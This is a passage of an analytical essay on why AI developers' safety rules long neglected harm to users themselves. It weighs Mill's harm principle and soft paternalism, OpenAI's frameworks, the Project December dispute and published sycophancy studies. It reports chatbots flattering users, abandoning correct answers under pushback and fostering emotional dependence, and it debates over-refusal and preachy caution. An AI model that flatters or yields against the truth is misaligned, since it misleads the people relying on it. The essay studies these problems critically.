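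By November 2025 OpenAI was searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm. It had also analysed a sample of conversations after releasing GPT-5 that August, and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries equate to 560,000 people. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that OpenAI could find such users once it looked for them.

This can be true even though OpenAI reported in the 2022 post that it already had classifiers for self-harm content, because it could filter text about self-harm for years without looking for users in trouble. OpenAI later said that its protections for people in crisis had sometimes failed partly because a classifier underestimated the severity of content it should have blocked.

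In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) tried to measure how far the rest of the field works this way. They collected 174 categories of harm from 17 taxonomies, the lists that filters, benchmarks and policies use, and asked whether each published definition described the model's output, the user's intent, or the user's situation. They could not code 30 of the definitions. Of the other 144 definitions, 104 described output, 25 described intent, and 15 described the user's state or the effect on the user.

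Fourteen of those 15 come from four frameworks about children and young people. The other comes from OpenAI's moderation tool, which has a category for speakers who say they are harming themselves or intend to. Egal and Taskin found no other classifier in live use that covers the user's own safety. All 14 categories in Anthropic's usage policy describe intent, as one would expect of rules for customers.

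The counts are weaker evidence for the frame than they look. A category can describe output and still protect the user. Llama Guard, Meta's filter, has a category for responses that encourage self-harm, and KORA, a child-safety benchmark, has one for content that encourages a child to depend on the system emotionally. Egal and Taskin code both as output. Filters also work on text, so their designers would probably define harms as kinds of text regardless of who they thought the victim was. The coding does show that the systems mostly check whether a message is forbidden and hardly ever assess how the person who wrote it is doing.

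Egal and Taskin looked more narrowly for any category that covers a child who tells a chatbot that someone is hurting her, and found none. They also wrote five conversations in which a child hints at danger and tried them on six consumer chatbots. None of the 30 responses included the open follow-up question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. All six chatbots recognised the harm and pointed to help in only one conversation, in which the child reported that a friend's father was hurting the friend and asked how to keep their conversations secret from the friend's parents.

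That conversation resembles what filters already screen for, since the victim was a third party and the user was asking for help with something suspect. It was also among the most explicit of the five, and the researchers wrote and scored all five, so the result is suggestive at best.

Their explanation of why the gap is hard to close is more persuasive. Every classifier they audited produces a flag meant to block, filter or refuse a message. This suits a message from an attacker. But if a child has just disclosed that someone is hurting her, suppressing the message makes things worse, and notifying a parent may too if that parent is responsible. A more sensitive detector would also flag thousands of ordinary complaints about family life.

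A hazard analysis would call for other measurements. In *JMIR Mental Health*, Morrin and co-authors (2026) propose recording how certain people have become after talking to a chatbot, whether they are still open to evidence against their beliefs, how strongly they want to continue, and how they sleep. They note that similar language can reflect very different states of mind. The sleepless man's letter might read the same as one from someone who had planned his resignation for a year.

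### The dangers that can hold back a model

Developers also publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they consider grave enough to delay a model. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three areas of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up the development of AI. It maintains a threat model for each and considers two main ways harm could occur. A malicious user could use the model to cause it, or a misaligned model could cause it on its own. The chatbot that flatters the sleepless man fits neither description well, unless "misaligned" is taken to include flattery.

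In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices match new laws in California and the European Union. The risks it listed included "harmful manipulation", but it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

Critics argue that this arrangement protects against personal harm much less than against catastrophic misuse. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) used interviews, diaries and focus groups over six months to study 18 American adults who were already using general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Most had started with work or school tasks and gradually moved on to personal matters. One participant noticed this shift only when wondering, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?"

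Vecchione and colleagues argue that safety frameworks are designed for acute harm and largely miss reliance that deepens over weeks. They also distinguish between recognising a risk and making it a priority. Their example is the flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew the update, but before the launch it had not treated flattery as a safety problem that could block release. By contrast, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold for bioweapons until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. The study had eighteen participants, so it cannot show how common the drift is, and they also described real benefits, such as support at hours when no therapist was available. But the evidence that OpenAI treats the two risks differently doesn't depend on the size of the study, because it comes from the company's framework and the April launch.

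OpenAI has a serious defence for focusing on severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It set the threshold that high so that the worst risks would get proportionate attention, and it has other safeguards for lesser harms. A tracked risk must also be plausible, measurable, impossible to bring about with the tools of 2021, and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. A company that can address only a few risks with extreme care has good reason to start with the harms it cannot undo. Nobody can recall an engineered pathogen, whereas OpenAI decided to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o two days after releasing it.

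OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025 on the same reasoning. It said that persuasion risks did not meet the criteria and that many needed society-wide solutions. It mentioned emotional well-being only as something it would continue to study. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

The point about remedy is weaker than it appears, because withdrawing a model does not undo what a user did while it was running, and a suicide is as irreversible as anything on OpenAI's list. The withdrawal was also only partial, because the company went back to its March version, which was one of the updates Altman had called "too sycophant-y".

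A harm can also be large without happening all at once. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in 2025. Most of the 560,000 users with possible signs of psychosis or mania may have been ill for reasons unconnected with a chatbot. But if ChatGPT made things gravely worse for one in a hundred of them, that would be 5,600 people, enough to count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition. Nobody has published a measurement of that fraction, so the calculation shows only that personal harm could reach the threshold.

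Severity doesn't explain the rest of the rules either. Spam for dubious medicines and racist roleplay could not kill thousands of people, yet OpenAI built systems to detect them. Its investigators were looking for fraud while nobody was searching for users in distress. If OpenAI had ranked these ordinary harms by severity, a user's suicide would have come well before spam.

Developers may have had other reasons for this order. The law requires companies to act on child exploitation material, and an investigator who catches one fraudster may protect hundreds of victims, while one who finds a distressed user can help only that user. But these reasons do not rule out the frame, because developers who had a malicious user in mind would also be expected to turn first to harms with an identifiable culprit.

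### Self-harm was on the list

Developers did write rules about self-harm, which is the obvious difficulty for this view. OpenAI included self-harm in its content categories in November 2021, and its guidelines for chatbots built on GPT-3 listed individual distress as a risk. If thinking about attackers had made the company overlook users who get hurt, both should be missing.

A defender of the view can answer that the assumption of a malicious user determined the form these rules took. Egal and Taskin's collection supports this, since most of its taxonomies include self-harm, mostly as a type of forbidden text. The definition they quote from OpenAI's moderation tool, which they consulted in August 2026, still uses the 2021 wording, including "depicts". One would expect this if someone had added a hazard to a list of offences.

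But this answer implies that developers knew users might harm themselves, so it no longer explains the gap as an oversight. Instead, it gives a narrower and probably more accurate account of why that knowledge led them to build a filter before they looked for the people in trouble.

The authorship of the 2022 post also counts against simple oversight as the explanation. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, two of its eight authors, Steven Adler and Gretchen Krueger, were working at OpenAI in 2020 when its safety and policy researchers looked into emotionally vulnerable users. The post doesn't discuss such users, perhaps because its subject was misuse, or perhaps because colleagues had disagreed about how much protection those users needed. The second reason would support one of the rival explanations.

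The view is weakest as an explanation of the first Model Spec, from May 2024. OpenAI wrote that document mainly to describe how a helpful assistant should behave, and it included guidance on users with mental health problems. A focus on attackers could easily lead OpenAI to leave flattery off a list of prohibited uses, but it is a much less plausible reason to leave flattery out of advice on how to treat users, especially advice that included a warning against trying to change anyone's mind. Respect for what users want seems a likelier explanation.

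## The view that an adult who asks should be answered

If OpenAI wrote the first Model Spec with the woman who wanted praise for her café investment in mind, and decided that her savings were her own business, it would have had respectable reasons. She knows her friend, her finances and her appetite for risk, and OpenAI knows almost nothing about them. A company that writes one set of rules for hundreds of millions of people will misjudge many of them if it tries to work out what is good for each, and nobody elected it to do that. Protective rules also lead to needless refusals and warnings for people who don't need protection.

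If developers reasoned this way, they left harm to the user out of their rules partly on principle. Philosophers defended this principle long before chatbots existed, and they also worked out its limits.

### Harm to others and harm to oneself

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force or social pressure against an adult only to prevent harm to other people, a view now called the harm principle. He wrote that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." A rule writer who followed this principle would write something close to the early usage policies, which had long prohibitions on fraud, malware and harassment but little about people who make bad decisions for themselves.

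Mill's reasons were largely practical. He thought that people usually know their own circumstances best, that they develop judgement by using it, and that when the public interferes in someone's private conduct, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place. These are claims about what tends to happen, so evidence can weaken them. If a developer knew that a certain kind of reply left most people worse off by their own standards, Mill's case against interfering would be weaker.

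Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, gave the principle a firmer basis in *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, a four-volume work of the 1980s. He compared a person's authority over her own life to a country's sovereignty over its territory, which a foreign army violates even if it governs better. He also defined harm more narrowly than everyday speech does. Under the harm principle, one person harms another only by both setting back his interests and wronging him. A boxer who breaks his opponent's nose sets back the opponent's interests but does not wrong him, because the opponent agreed to the fight.

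The old legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria* holds that no wrong is done to someone who consents. It matters more for chatbots than Mill's principle alone, because a developer's model supplies the answer the user asks for. Feinberg treated such two-party cases separately and held that the consent of the person who asks clears the provider of wronging him. On this reasoning, a developer whose model gives an adult the harmful reply he wanted has wronged nobody, provided that his request amounts to valid consent.

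Gerald Dworkin's essay *Paternalism* (1972) defines paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty for reasons that refer only to that person's own good. Dworkin counted a ban on making cigarettes as paternalism toward smokers, although it restricts manufacturers, because smokers could avoid the harm by choosing not to smoke. A rule requiring a chatbot to refuse can therefore be paternalistic toward the user even though it binds only the developer. The same reasoning matters for flattery, because protecting people from a harm they cannot avoid by choosing differently is ordinary protection, like protection against fraud.

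### Soft and hard paternalism

Feinberg distinguished two positions that people often treat as one. A soft paternalist interferes with a person's choice only when it may not really be his own, because he is confused, misinformed, under pressure or not in his right mind. She may also delay him briefly to find out whether it is. Once she is satisfied that he understands and means it, she lets him go ahead. A hard paternalist would stop him anyway if the choice were bad enough.

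Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected the hard kind. He doubted that the soft kind deserved the name, since protecting someone from a choice he didn't make voluntarily does not override his will. He thought someone could take up a risky sport on a whim, but that the more serious and less reversible the possible harm, the stronger the evidence should be that the choice is voluntary.

The man who has hardly slept for a week and wants help with a resignation letter illustrates the difference between soft and hard paternalism. A soft paternalist would notice his sleeplessness and his claim of a great discovery, and would want to know whether he will still want to resign after a few nights' rest. If he had been planning to resign for a year, she would help him write the letter. A hard paternalist might refuse to help because she thinks leaving a good job in this economy is foolish. Most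 people who complain about preachy chatbots object to hard paternalism, and a developer could agree with them and still be a soft paternalist.

### What OpenAI wrote about freedom

The developers' texts contain much of this thinking. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI listed users' freedom first among its general principles, ahead of minimising harm. Partly to avoid paternalism, it also preferred guidelines that can be overridden. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, thereby permits it to swear. In 2026 OpenAI added the political argument that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

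One of OpenAI's examples is close to Dworkin's. If a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification. The people the business would harm are mostly customers who choose to smoke, so the example is what one would expect from a company that took the harm principle seriously.

OpenAI was less careful about Mill's harm principle when it described the risk of harmful instructions. It wrote that these cases, both self-harm and violence, are especially difficult because "they involve a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm". For Mill only self-harm is difficult, because nobody has a claim to help with hurting someone else, and refusing that help takes away nothing the principle protects. OpenAI treated the two alike, so it seems to have been weighing user satisfaction against harm in general,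 as companies often do, rather than following Mill.

Respect for autonomy can also be a reason to withhold what someone asked for. When a user says she isn't sure she likes her boyfriend any more and asks whether to leave him, OpenAI's approved reply is that only she can decide. OpenAI marks a plain "yes" as a violation because it answers the question for her. This is defensible, since a stranger who has heard two sentences about a relationship shouldn't decide whether it ends, but the user is an adult who asked for an opinion and did not get one.

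Sam Altman stated the principle more simply several times in 2025. In August, when GPT-5 had just replaced GPT-4o and many users were grieving for the older model, he wrote that OpenAI would generally "treat adult users like adults". TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT* quotes him as adding that this would sometimes mean "pushing back on users to ensure they are getting what they really want". This addition is compatible with soft paternalism only if OpenAI can reliably tell what users really want.

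In the September post *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) described the goal as extending freedom as far as possible without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom. For example, he wrote that the model should flirt with an adult who asks for it. It should not by default give instructions for suicide, but it should help an adult write a story in which a character dies by suicide. With teenagers, it should neither flirt nor help with such a story.

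In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would relax its restrictions and allow erotica for verified adults. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will become friendly again* (2025) reports his explanation that the company had restricted ChatGPT out of caution about mental health, which made it "less useful/enjoyable" for many people who had no such problems. It is fair to object that protective rules burden people who don't need them. But the objection depends partly on another of his claims, reported in Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025), that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues".

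The next day, after heavy criticism, Altman came closest to Mill's position. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that he compared the policy to age limits on films and said OpenAI would still not allow things that harm others. The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Scrambles to Clear Up His ChatGPT Porn Post* quotes the same post, in which he promised to treat users in a mental health crisis "very different" from other users and to help people reach their long-term goals "without being paternalistic". Together, these statements form a fairly coherent soft paternalism, with protection for minors and people in crisis and freedom for everyone else. Altman did not explain how ChatGPT would tell who was in crisis.

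OpenAI does not seem to have treated adult freedom as urgent, though. It had promised the erotica for December, but The Next Web (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had postponed the launch twice, saying it needed to work on the chatbot's intelligence and personality and make it more proactive.

It is also hard to judge OpenAI's motive from the statements, because treating adults as adults was good for business. Axios noted that the change could help OpenAI sell subscriptions. Two months earlier, Altman had told an interviewer that he was proud of the company for not adding a "sex bot avatar", his example of something that would increase growth but conflict with its long-term goal. Written erotica is a different product from an avatar, so he did not directly contradict himself. But a case in which OpenAI had deferred to its users against its own interests would be much better evidence of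 principle. In its best-known early dispute about consent, OpenAI did not defer to them.

### The closure of Samantha

Jason Rohrer, an independent game developer, launched the website Project December in September 2020. It ran on GPT-3 and offered a chatbot named Samantha, after the AI in the film *Her*. Rohrer had designed the chatbot to be friendly, warm and curious. Visitors could also make their own chatbots. Joshua Barbeau, a writer and actor, made one that imitated his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, who had died of liver disease in 2012. He needed only a sample of how she might talk and a short description of the two roles.

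After the *San Francisco Chronicle* published Barbeau's story in July 2021, the site became popular and Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. Within days, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021), OpenAI raised concerns that people could train these chatbots to be racist or overtly sexual. The Algorithmic Bridge's *When AI can revive the dead*, a commentator's account of the case, lists three conditions for keeping the service. Rohrer had to stop users from making their own chatbots, filter out sensitive topics, and add a tool to monitor conversations for toxic language. OpenAI also acknowledged by email that some users had "had positive experiences and found value" in the project.

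Rohrer refused, and OpenAI cut off his access that September. "People are consenting adults," he told *The Register*, "that can choose to talk to an AI for their own purposes." He called a conversation with a chatbot the most private kind possible, since no other person is involved. He also objected that a filter would need a thorough understanding of language to judge reliably whether a sentence was safe, and that the only system with such an understanding was GPT-3, which was the system OpenAI was worried about.

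Barbeau's experience was the best evidence on Rohrer's side. Barbeau always knew he wasn't talking to Jessica, and over a few months of conversations he felt better about his loss. Jessica's family supported him but had doubts. Her sister asked whether he would have to grieve a second time if the AI became unavailable.

The ban on custom chatbots is the hardest condition to defend without hard paternalism. Barbeau was an adult, nobody had deceived him, and he got roughly what he hoped for. A soft paternalist might have wanted the site to warn bereaved users or check on them after some weeks, but would have had no reason to forbid the practice. The one argument from harm to others is that imitating Jessica without her permission might have wronged her, since Feinberg held that some of a person's interests survive her death. Her family's support makes this argument difficult to sustain, and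 OpenAI seems not to have raised it.

The case for monitoring is stronger than Rohrer allowed. Mill's principle gives little reason to search for crude or racist remarks that no third party could overhear. But Rohrer defended his site by saying that its users were consenting adults, while also saying that he didn't want to make their uses of Samantha his business. If he never looked, he could not know whether a visitor was fourteen or in the middle of a breakdown. Soft paternalism requires at least some checking, which reduces the privacy that Rohrer was right to value.

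A simpler defence of OpenAI was that it didn't have to supply him. An opinion piece in The Next Web (2021) took this line, arguing that there was nothing unimaginative in a company's decision not to support a "silly little snake oil project". A company may normally choose its customers, and the harm principle does not oblige anyone to sell. Calling the project snake oil is a different argument, because it implies that users were being fooled, and Barbeau wasn't. In a post that Gadgets 360 (2021) reproduced, Rohrer claimed that OpenAI had not only ended the contract but was also searching all prompts for the name Samantha and closing any matching accounts. If true, that would look more like suppression than a refusal to supply, but only Rohrer's word supports it.

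The dispute is evidence against the idea that respect for consent shaped OpenAI's earliest rules. In 2021 Rohrer, an outside developer, appealed to the consent of adult users, and OpenAI overruled him. Rohrer said the company was also thinking about harm to the user, because it feared a machine that might tell people to kill themselves. Four years later Altman was making much the same argument as Rohrer. OpenAI was entitled to change its mind, and its models had improved a great deal by then, but a principle it adopted later cannot explain what it left out of the rules in 2021.

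### Mill's exceptions

Mill himself did not think that children, or anyone else who still needs other people's care, should get whatever they ask for. OpenAI's separate rules for teenagers fit this exclusion. Altman also wrote that the company will treat a user as a minor when its age-prediction system leaves the user's age in doubt. Some adults will therefore lose freedoms that they are entitled to, as usually happens under soft paternalism when the person checking can't see whom he is dealing with.

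Mill's other exception concerns people who don't know about a danger. If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, Mill says, anyone may seize him and pull him back. This doesn't infringe his liberty, because liberty is doing what one wants, and he doesn't want to fall into the river. If he only risks falling, others should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

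In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has not slept for two nights feels incredible and close to universal truths, and asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. The approved reply mentions the lack of sleep and suggests that he rest and talk to someone he trusts. OpenAI counts cheerfully listing the flights as a violation. A user who had slept would get the flights, so the rule concerns the user's state rather than the wisdom of going to Iceland.

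This view is harder to apply to dangers that nobody has measured. Mark Cuban, the investor, objected to the erotica plan partly because "we just don't know yet how addictive LLMs can be." Reservoir Samples' *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, written by someone at OpenAI, warned that making it easier to withdraw from demanding human relationships might have consequences "we don't know we're signing up for". A bystander could warn the man on the bridge of a known danger, but an honest warning to these users would have to say that the risk is unknown. Adults do accept unknown risks, so this is no reason to forbid companionship, but it is a good reason for the developer to measure the risk and publish what it finds.

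### Allowing a choice and supplying the means

Mill's principle limits compulsion. Someone who declines to help a man harm himself has not compelled him to do anything, so a developer can refuse such a request without breaking the principle. Defenders of the permissive view need a reason to count a company's refusal as interference.

OpenAI expects AI to become a foundational technology, "analogous to basic internet infrastructure", and says that it therefore imposes rules that nobody can override only when it thinks they are necessary for everyone. Mill feared social pressure as much as the law, and he would probably have worried if a handful of companies came to supply most people's information and advice, because a refusal by all of them would start to resemble that pressure.

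The comparison with an internet provider works for information but badly for much else, because a provider carries messages that other people wrote, whereas a chatbot writes its own. When the chatbot writes that the café investor's plan is brilliant, those words come from OpenAI's training, and a company bears more responsibility for what its own product writes than for messages it only carries.

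Mill also held that whatever a person may do, others must be free to advise him to do, but he thought this was doubtful when the adviser makes a living by encouraging bad choices. He discussed people who run gambling houses, found arguments on both sides, and did not settle the matter. A chatbot company is in a similar position, at least when it earns more from people who come back every night. This suggests that someone outside the company should check its claim that a lonely man wants to talk to ChatGPT, though it would not justify stopping him.

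### Preferences that the developer helped to make

A company shows a user less respect by deferring to his preference if the company produced that preference. Developers train chatbots partly on what users rate highly, users get used to the result, and the company then cites their preferences as its reason for supplying more. Philosophers use the related term adaptive preferences for wants that people adjust to fit what is available. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) named the problem after the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. With a chatbot the adjustment can run the other way, because the chatbot is always available and the user may lose interest in alternatives.

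The return of GPT-4o is the obvious case. Even after OpenAI withdrew its most flattering version, the model remained agreeable, and many users became attached to it and protested when GPT-5 replaced it. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* quotes one who wrote of being "extra depressed" and relapsing into an eating disorder since OpenAI's updates. OpenAI brought the model back for people who paid $20 a month. These users really did want it, and taking away something that people lean on can hurt them, as Jessica Pereira's sister had pointed out. But OpenAI had helped to create that wish and was now charging them to satisfy it.

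Altman saw part of this. In a post about the episode, he said he worried most about people who feel better after talking to ChatGPT but are "unknowingly nudged away from their longer term well-being (however they define it)". This is a soft paternalist's worry, because it leaves users to define their own well-being. "Unknowingly" also implies that they haven't consented to the nudge.

The objection has limits. Novelists, cooks and football clubs shape the tastes they later satisfy, and few people think their customers have stopped choosing. It would be wrong, though, to shape people's tastes in a way they would reject if they understood it. Applying that test requires some account of what people would endorse if they thought about it, and Anthropic has tried to write one.

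### Anthropic's account of long-term wellbeing

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* lists both autonomy and wellbeing among the things Claude should attend to in order to be helpful, along with a person's immediate wishes, deeper goals and unstated standards. Autonomy means respecting the user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude may say so but should then fix it that way. Wellbeing means giving weight to the user's long-term flourishing, without being paternalistic or dishonest.

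Anthropic defines acceptable reliance on Claude as the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, and Claude should simply write it. That may not suit someone who has said she wants to improve her own skills. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

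This is a good test because it uses the person's own standards, which rules out most hard paternalism. But those standards can change over time. On the first evening, the lonely man would probably not endorse a habit that led him to stop calling his friends. After two hundred evenings, he might sincerely endorse it because he has come to find his friends tiring. If Claude goes by his later view, it can end up approving whatever the habit has done to him, but if it goes by his earlier view, it overrules a change of mind he is entitled to. It might be reasonable to give more weight to the earlier view when the chatbot helped cause the change, but Claude would need to remember the earlier conversations to do this.

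Anthropic also appeals to common experience, saying that people often see flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation as corrosive, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. A developer need not choose between these faults, since a friend can avoid both. Anthropic says caution can do harm too, and gives the example of a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when emotional subjects come up. It fears that training Claude to follow this rule even when doing so does not serve the person could teach it to care more about covering itself than about the person.

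Anthropic allows its business customers to be more restrictive. A company that builds on Claude may tell it not to discuss emotionally difficult topics even if users ask, and Anthropic describes such an instruction as having little potential for harm. So an adult in distress may go without an answer because of a company's preference rather than for his own good. Anthropic is presumably right that most people would not want grief counselling from an airline's booking assistant. It calls the question of how much latitude to give users themselves "frankly, a difficult one".

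The constitution dates from 2026, so it cannot show what anyone was thinking in 2022. But it shows that a developer can put respect for adults and a rule against flattery in the same passage without contradiction. Respect for adults therefore does not explain why some developers left out a rule against flattery.

### Where the principle explains the gap

Developers had rules on self-harm from the start, so the principle explains the limits of those rules better than it explains any omission. It accounts for Altman's exception for fiction, the removal of the word "depicts" from the usage policies, and OpenAI's instruction to keep talking to a user in distress. It does not imply that an adult who asks for a suicide method should get one. Feinberg thought that a person could in principle choose to die voluntarily. A developer can agree with him and still refuse, because death is irreversible,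 so the evidence that the choice is voluntary should be correspondingly strong, and a few typed messages cannot provide it.

The principle is strongest when applied to companionship, which many adults want. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a survey by a counselling firm in which nearly one in three of 1,012 American adults reported at least one intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot, though the share is high enough to raise doubts about how respondents understood the question. Some adults who want companionship from a chatbot, like Barbeau, know what they are talking to and feel better for it. A developer who respected them would hesitate to forbid it, and might well write no rule until evidence of harm appeared. OpenAI's record from late 2022 to October 2025 is consistent with that explanation, but also with others. OpenAI did not mention consent when it stopped reviewing chatbots in 2022,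 and its remark about avoiding paternalism came only in February 2025.

Flattery is different when users have not asked for it. The users who received the April 2025 update to GPT-4o did not ask for a model that would praise them more, and most could not have known that they had one. By Dworkin's reasoning about cigarettes, a rule against this would not be paternalistic, since the people it protects could not have avoided the harm by choosing differently. It would restrict only the developer. OpenAI lists avoiding sycophancy among the defaults that users can override, so a woman who wants a cheerleader for her café can ask for one. Unrequested flattery conflicts with OpenAI's position on truthfulness and objectivity, which is that a user who wants something different should have to say so explicitly, because these standards "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".

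Respect for users may still have made the problem harder to see. OpenAI wrote in good faith in May 2024 that a model should not try to change anyone's mind, and someone who holds that view could easily come to see disagreement as a kind of interference. If that happened at OpenAI, the company misread the tradition. Mill wrote that we may remonstrate with a man, reason with him, persuade him or entreat him for his own good, but not compel him. The café investor would still have been free to invest if a chatbot had told her that her figures didn't add up.

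## The view that the harms were foreseen and left untested

According to this view, developers already knew about these harms. By 2023, researchers had measured flattery in the leading chatbots, and OpenAI's staff had seen people fall in love with a chatbot built on its technology. But OpenAI had no test for flattery or dependence that could block a launch, and the staff who raised concerns could not stop a release. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own documents, the most useful of which describe the flattering update to GPT-4o of April 2025.

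### Companions in 2020

Replika, an app for creating AI friends, used OpenAI's technology during the pandemic, when the app boomed. Many users fell in love with their companions, according to the app's head of AI at the time. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to cope with depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the company's model with questions about eating disorders and suicide and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

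Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that two years before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's staff argued about companionship and emotional manipulation in memos and on Slack. Krueger and others thought it was risky to let Replika use OpenAI's technology. Some of their colleagues made the argument from consent, that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. Replika and OpenAI eventually stopped working together. Krueger told the reporters in 2025 that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

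She was speaking with hindsight, but she had run her tests at the time. Those urging caution also largely got what they wanted, since OpenAI prohibited adult content in 2021 and limited the purposes of chatbots built on its API. The charge of inaction therefore applies to the later period, when OpenAI stopped reviewing other companies' chatbots and released an open-ended one of its own.

Researchers were describing the same danger in public. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) lists over-reliance on human-like chatbots as a risk and gives the example of an anxious user who asks a chatbot for therapy or friendship. It notes that people respond socially to these chatbots even when they know they are talking to a machine, so disclosing this may not protect them. But it classes the risk as "anticipated" and calls for more analysis of how likely it is. At that point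 researchers had foreseen the harm, but nobody had shown how common it would be.

### Measuring flattery

The evidence on sycophancy was stronger. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra warned that training on human judgements might produce models that seek approval. The next year, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained only to be helpful. In their multiple-choice questions, the user first described his views on a subject such as politics or philosophy, and the models tended to choose the answer that matched them.

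Those were artificial tests, and nobody knew whether products in everyday use behaved the same way. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, published in October 2023, Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2. They asked each assistant to comment on a poem, an argument or a solution to a maths problem, and then asked again after adding that the user really liked or really disliked it. They used GPT-4 to judge whether the comments had become more positive. The assistants praised a text when the user said he liked it and were harder on the same text when he said he disliked it.

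"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" reports that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of factual questions when the user replied to its answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer along with the question, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. GPT-4 was the least affected.

To look for the cause, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic and had GPT-4 label how each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user. They then estimated how much each feature affected the chance that people would prefer a reply. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, and truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed the probability by more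 than about six percentage points.

A preference model is a program that learns from such comparisons and then scores replies during training. Sharma and colleagues tested the one behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions, comparing its scores for convincing replies that agreed with the user and replies that corrected the user. It scored the agreeable reply above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable reply higher almost half the time.

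OpenAI almost certainly knew about this work, because it had given the researchers credits to run its models. Anthropic also knew about the problem, but that was not enough to prevent it. It had a test for sycophancy in 2022, and a year later Claude 1.3 still gave way on nearly every question.

Later research has made the cause less clear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, counts agreement as sycophantic only when the user said something that needed correcting. In three large sets of human comparisons, people more often preferred the more agreeable reply, but the margin was only 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in a survey across five countries. Much of this margin came from cases where the user was right.

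This weakens the simple explanation that people like flattery and models learn it from them, but it does not make ratings from a product's own users safe. Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on replies to their own questions, is probably the closest of the three to ChatGPT's thumbs-up button. When its users made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, they favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. In the five-country survey, that margin was slightly negative.

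### The GPT-4o system card

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) has a section headed "Anthropomorphization and Emotional Reliance". It reports that testers had used language suggesting a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these remarks appeared benign but wanted to know how such attachments might develop over longer periods. It suggested that users might form relationships with the model that reduced their need for other people, which could help the lonely but affect healthy relationships. It added that a model that remembers details about a user could create a potential for dependence. OpenAI said it intended to study emotional reliance further.

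OpenAI handled other risks differently. During testing, the model had occasionally imitated the voice of the person speaking to it. OpenAI built a classifier to stop this and reported that it caught every meaningful deviation from the approved voices in internal tests. OpenAI says testers' findings led it to create several measurements of this kind. For attachment, however, testers' remarks led only to a plan for research. The model had been available in ChatGPT since May, three months before the card came out.

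OpenAI did carry out that research in the autumn of 2024, when its safety researchers worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people who used it daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that voice made no difference and that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The finding doesn't show whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people used it more. But it should have made OpenAI cautious about treating more use as a sign of a better model, which the company was still doing the following spring.

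### The update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) came out on May 2, a week after the release, and is much more detailed.

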